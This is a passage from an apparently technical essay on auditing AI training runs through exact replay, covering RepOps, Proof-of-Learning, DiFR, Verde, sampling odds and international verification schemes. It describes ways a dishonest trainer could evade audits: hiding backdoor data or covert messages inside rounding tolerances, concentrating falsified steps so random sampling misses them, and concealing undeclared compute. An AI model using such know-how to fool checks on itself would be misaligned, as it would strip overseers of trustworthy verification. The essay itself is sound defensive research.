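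Gensyn says in the release notes for recent versions of its inference software that more operators now match CPU results byte for byte on Apple silicon, which implies that some did not before. The inference software may not use the same kernels as Open-1B, but a replay on a Mac would be a useful early test.

An auditor also has to trust RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary even though they published the training code. If the trainer and the auditor run the same closed library, an error in it affects both and their hashes still match. During development, the 8-bit backward pass of attention returned zero for every query gradient, and a replay with the same faulty version would have matched. Donaghy and colleagues noticed the fault because the gradient norm kept rising, and they fixed it before the released run.

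A second library that follows the same rules could guard against such errors, but the published description alone is not precise enough to write one. According to it, training skips five optimizer steps whenever the gradient norm exceeds 5, which happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. Yet the highest norm, 7.06, occurred at step 247, during the warm-up. The rule was presumably inactive then, but an auditor who applied it as written would skip that update and wrongly fail the run.

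The order of addition between nodes is also ambiguous. When the number of nodes is not a power of two, the text starts with the largest remaining block, whereas the pseudocode starts with the smallest. With six nodes only two blocks remain, so the order makes no difference, but with seven there would be three, and the two versions could give different bits.

Gensyn warns that version 0.6.0 of its inference software changed the bits returned by one normalization kernel, so some results recorded with version 0.5.0 no longer verify, and it tells users to check those results with a compatible older version. Likewise, auditors can check Open-1B only while they can still obtain and run the version of RepOps that trained it.

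## How exact a match an audit needs

Open-1B trained several times more slowly than it would have in ordinary PyTorch, mostly because every bit had to be reproducible. An auditor who accepts results within a tolerance doesn't require this slowdown. Whether an exact match is worth the slowdown depends on how much a dishonest trainer could hide within the tolerance, and on who the auditor is.

### Checks that accept near matches

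Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed an early scheme of this kind. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, together with the settings, the list of examples in each batch and signatures of the data. The auditor loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the segment if

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the auditor's result, W is the trainer's next saved set and δ is the tolerance. To save time, the auditor checks only the few segments in each epoch where the weights moved furthest, because honest updates tend to be small and errors in a false record should be easiest to see in large ones. The auditor also tests whether the initial weights look like random draws from the claimed distribution.

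The tolerance has to cover the rounding differences between honest machines, and these build up over a segment. A trainer who saves checkpoints less often therefore needs a looser tolerance. Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates, which leaves a lot of room. A batch in the main part of Open-1B's training has 1,152 windows of text. If the windows' gradients are mostly independent noise, replacing one window changes the total gradient by about

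√(2 / 1,152) ≈ 4%

The resulting change in the weights is a small fraction of one update, so it would pass. Later papers found that proof-of-learning records could be forged.

Newer checks use more carefully chosen tolerances. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks text generation instead of training. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampling program adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they add the same noise, so they can choose different tokens only if their scores differ. The auditor recomputes the totals and measures how far the provider's token falls below the highest total. If the auditor's totals are 5.30 for its top token and 5.28 for the provider's, the shortfall is 0.02, which rounding could explain, whereas a shortfall of 3 would be suspicious.

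To set the threshold, the auditor runs the model on trusted machines and records how large the shortfalls normally are. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between the declared BF16 model and one with weights compressed to 4 bits. A second version, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, needed two tokens.

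Such checks are appealing because they take little work and run on ordinary kernels. The token version works with an unmodified inference program and requires only the text and the seed from the provider. The auditor can also process a finished answer in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. In training, Su and colleagues' OVIG similarly accepts small differences in gradients.

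The weakness appears when a violation is about as small as the differences between honest setups. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 with their standard score when they pooled results from several honest hardware setups. They could when the auditor used the same GPU type, layout and software as the provider. Matching hardware also reduced the data the provider had to send for comparing internal values. Detecting a compressed attention cache with near-perfect accuracy required 0.28 bytes per token when both parties used H200s, and 7.25 bytes when the provider used A100s and the auditor H200s.

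An auditor also has to decide which differences to accept as honest. One widely used inference program differed from the reference about as much as a version with a compressed cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left the program out of the honest group for that model, but another auditor could reasonably have included it and set a looser threshold.

They agree that checking is simple when both parties run the same deterministic kernels on the same device, because the auditor can test for equality. They expect tolerances to remain necessary where providers use many kinds of GPU and software.

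### What equal bits add

An auditor can check whether two sets of weights are equal by comparing their hashes, but needs the weights themselves to measure the distance between them. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes for all 80,957 steps of Open-1B take about 2.6 MB. The full training state, with BF16 weights and two FP32 averages, takes about 16 GB, and saving it at every step would take 1.3 petabytes. An auditor still needs some saved states to start from, and saving one every 100 steps takes about 13 TB.

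Segment length also stops affecting how strict the check is. If the arithmetic is reproducible, an honest auditor gets the same bits after one step or 10,000, so the trainer can choose the checkpoint interval based only on storage and compute.

Any mismatch is grounds for a dispute, so there is no threshold to argue about, but a mismatch does not show who is at fault. Srivastava and colleagues describe a procedure that lets a judge with little computing power decide. Each party arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, where each leaf is the hash of one saved state and each higher node is the hash of the two nodes below it. The single hash at the top, the root, therefore depends on every saved state in the run.

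Suppose a run has eight saved states, and the parties agree on the first five but not on the last three. Their roots differ, so they search for the first disagreement:

1. They compare the nodes that cover states 1 to 4. These match, so the first difference is among states 5 to 8.
2. They compare the nodes that cover states 5 and 6. These differ.
3. They compare the leaves for state 5. These match, so the parties first disagree at state 6.

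Each round halves the number of candidates. Since 2¹⁶ is 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072, finding the first differing step among 80,957 takes 17 rounds. The judge then repeats only that step.

The procedure also protects the trainer, because an auditor cannot win just by claiming that the model is wrong. A trainer who refuses to reveal a node in time fails the audit.

An honest run can fail an audit that requires an exact match. If a faulty chip corrupts one number during training, the trainer publishes a hash that nobody else can reproduce. The parties therefore need a rule for such faults, such as letting the trainer disclose the affected step and resume from the last good state. The audit could instead accept small differences, but then it would also miss small acts of cheating.

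### Paying two providers and settling their disputes

Arun and colleagues built a similar search into Verde, a system for clients who cannot train a model themselves. It uses refereed delegation, in which the client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they differ, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client, finds out which one is wrong. The client gets the right result as long as at least one provider is honest, but accepts a false one if they all collude.

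Verde first finds the training step where the providers diverged. Each provider sends the hashes of N evenly spaced checkpoints at once. The referee picks the first interval where the hashes differ, and the providers rerun that interval, saving N checkpoints within it. They repeat this until the interval is a single step. Hashes are short, so sending many together is more efficient than exchanging them one at a time. With N = 20, a run of 80,957 steps takes four rounds, compared with 17 if each round halved the interval.

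The repeated work is a fraction of the original run:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1 / (N − 1)

This is about 5% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100. For an 8-billion-parameter model, storing the FP32 weights takes a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes, depending on the number of checkpoints.

Verde then searches within the step. It lists every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the providers differ and settles the dispute in one of three ways:

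- If the providers name different operations or connections, the referee checks them against the model that the client specified.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which they agreed.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

Recomputing a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The hash for a step in the first search is the root of a tree over these operations, so a provider cannot change its account of that step in the second search.

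Verde's audit does not work with a tolerance, or with chips that round differently. If an honest provider's GPU adds numbers in a different order, its results would diverge at the first rounding difference, and the referee might rule against the provider. Verde therefore relies on RepOps.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the total computation is less than ten times that of an ordinary run, whereas cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much as an ordinary run. Their estimate comes from FP32 tests. With Donaghy and colleagues' much slower BF16 kernels, two providers with one node each would need about 24 times the computing time of one ordinary BF16 run. That is still far less than a proof requires, but few clients would pay for that much computation when training a large model.

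### How many steps to check

An auditor without a second full run to compare against can check a random sample of steps. If a fraction f of the steps is false and every check of a false step exposes it, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The result hardly depends on the length of the run, but a weaker check needs a larger sample. If a tolerance lets half the false steps through, the same 300 checks succeed only 78% of the time.

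Sampling is poor at finding rare violations. If only one of 80,957 steps is false, checking 800 steps at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 76,900 steps. This matters because the few data points needed for a backdoor could all fit into one batch.

| False steps | Steps checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the run | 300 | 95% |
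| 1% of the run, if each check misses half | 300 | 78% |
| 1 in 80,957 | 800 | 1% |
| 1 in 80,957 | 76,900 | 95% |

The formula also assumes that the auditor can start at any step. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, it is more efficient to replay whole segments. If the false steps are scattered at random, replaying three segments of 100 steps gives the same 95% chance of catching one as replaying 300 separate steps. If a trainer concentrated them in eight of the 810 segments, the auditor would have to replay about 250 segments for the same chance, which would take one H100 roughly 260 days.

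Many auditors together can check every step, as Donaghy and colleagues plan for Open-1B, but they should divide the steps among themselves. If they chose steps at random instead, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover all 80,957 steps, nearly 12 times as many.

Whichever method the auditor uses, the trainer has to publish the hashes before learning which steps the auditor will check. Otherwise the trainer could prepare honest results for just those steps.

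In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest adding low-compute tests that cover every segment, since replaying randomly chosen segments is unlikely to catch a record that is false at only a few points. An auditor can look for sudden jumps in the weights, or test whether each checkpoint fits unusually well to the data it was just trained on, as models tend to. These tests are heuristics that a few poisoned examples might not trigger, so an auditor who needs to rule out even a single false step has to replay every step.

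### What different auditors need

The kind of reproducibility that an audit requires depends on the auditor's machines and on whom the auditor trusts.

| Auditor | What the audit requires | Ways to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the trainer's chip model, software and layout | Run-to-run determinism | Deterministic kernels and a full record of the configuration |
| Has other chips but trusts the trainer's software | Cross-hardware reproducibility, plus layout invariance or an imitation of the original layout | Fixed-order arithmetic, exact sums, a rounding log or emulation |
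| Trusts neither the trainer's chips nor its software | Cross-hardware reproducibility on machines and code that the auditor has checked | Independently written software that follows published rules of arithmetic |

An auditor with identical chips can usually reproduce a training run bit for bit if the trainer used deterministic kernels. That is probably enough for a company checking its own cloud provider or a regulator that can rent the same GPUs.

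An auditor whose chips differ from the trainer's has to choose among more demanding methods. Fixed-order arithmetic and exact sums put the extra work mainly on the trainer, while emulation puts it mainly on the auditor. Emulation also does not yet cover a whole training step.

The hardest case is a rival state that suspects hidden functions in the trainer's chips or software. A closed library such as RepOps would not satisfy that state, which would need a specification precise enough for its own programmers to implement. An emulator that runs on ordinary processors is attractive because the state can use processors it trusts.

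Early proposals for checking international AI agreements assumed that replays would match only approximately. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments. The chips' owner would later have to produce a record of the training that led to those weights. Inspectors would replay parts of it on a "trusted cluster", a disconnected set of machines that both sides accept, to keep the data and model secret. Shavit expected hardware noise to make even repeated runs of the same training diverge.

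Baker and colleagues also propose replaying random segments on trusted clusters, and they leave open whether the match must be exact. The parties could eliminate hardware variation or, if the variation does not hide the signs of a violation, model it statistically. They note that random hardware variation was small compared with those signs in some training experiments, and that eliminating it for inference seems to add little overhead.

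Cankaya, writing a year later, argues that rival states need an exact match because an adversary may comply only when cheating would probably be caught. Such an adversary could use unexplained rounding differences to hide undeclared work on a server or messages in a model's output. A statistical check can limit how much information passes this way but cannot reduce it to zero. With exact recomputation, the check is pass or fail.

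The two positions are compatible if they apply to different rules. A state that secretly trains a model with ten times the permitted computation has to falsify a large part of its records, and a check with a tolerance could expose that. A rule against particular training data or hidden communication can be broken with a few examples or a few bits, which a tolerance can hide. For training in BF16, an auditor who uses only independent hardware and software cannot yet perform the exact check that Cankaya wants.

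### What a match proves

If every step matches, the declared starting state, data and code produce the declared result. Hatta compares this to reproducible builds in ordinary software, where anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to the distributed program. In both cases, a match doesn't show that the result is harmless, because faithfully compiling harmful source code produces a harmful program.

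A match therefore does not show that the training data were harmless. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an audit does not remove a model's biases, though it shows people exactly which data to examine for them. Every replay would still match if the published dataset contained a poisoned document. A match rules out undisclosed data, but inspecting the 400 billion disclosed tokens remains a large, separate task for the auditor.

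The auditor also has to inspect the code. Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties of a declared run. A run is faithful if executing it gives the claimed result, and unique if nobody could practically have produced a faithful record without doing the declared work. Matching bits establish faithfulness for the steps the auditor replayed. For uniqueness, the auditor also has to check, for instance, that the initial weights and data order are verifiably random and that the code performs ordinary gradient descent. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which set of such conditions would be enough.

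A match also does not rule out other training. A company could publish a reproducible run and secretly train a second model on other chips. Shavit made this point about voluntary disclosure of training records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a separate goal of showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and defines "large" by the amount of computation. It warns that the size of a run is a useful proxy for danger now but is unlikely to remain sufficient.

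To find undeclared runs, inspectors have to sample chips as well as training steps. In Shavit's scheme, each chip saves a hash about once every ten days. A run of 10²⁵ operations, completed within 30 days, would occupy about 4% of an owner's 100,000 H100s, and 95% of those chips would hold at least one hash from it. For a 90% chance of finding such a run, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year and have a reliable register of who owns which chips. Baker and colleagues add other measures, including power meters, network traffic recorders, interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

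Slow reproducible arithmetic can make this part of the job harder. One of Baker and colleagues' methods estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken if the owner ran it efficiently, then looks for hours left over:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Open-1B's training reached about 5%, while ordinary PyTorch reached 26.6% for the same model on the same six nodes. An auditor who assumed 26.6% could account for only about a fifth of the chip-hours. The rest would be enough to train the same model four more times with ordinary kernels.

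The auditor could avoid a false accusation by timing the declared software on a trusted cluster, but would then have to check that the trainer had not deliberately slowed the software down. Emulation avoids this problem because the trainer keeps its fast kernels.
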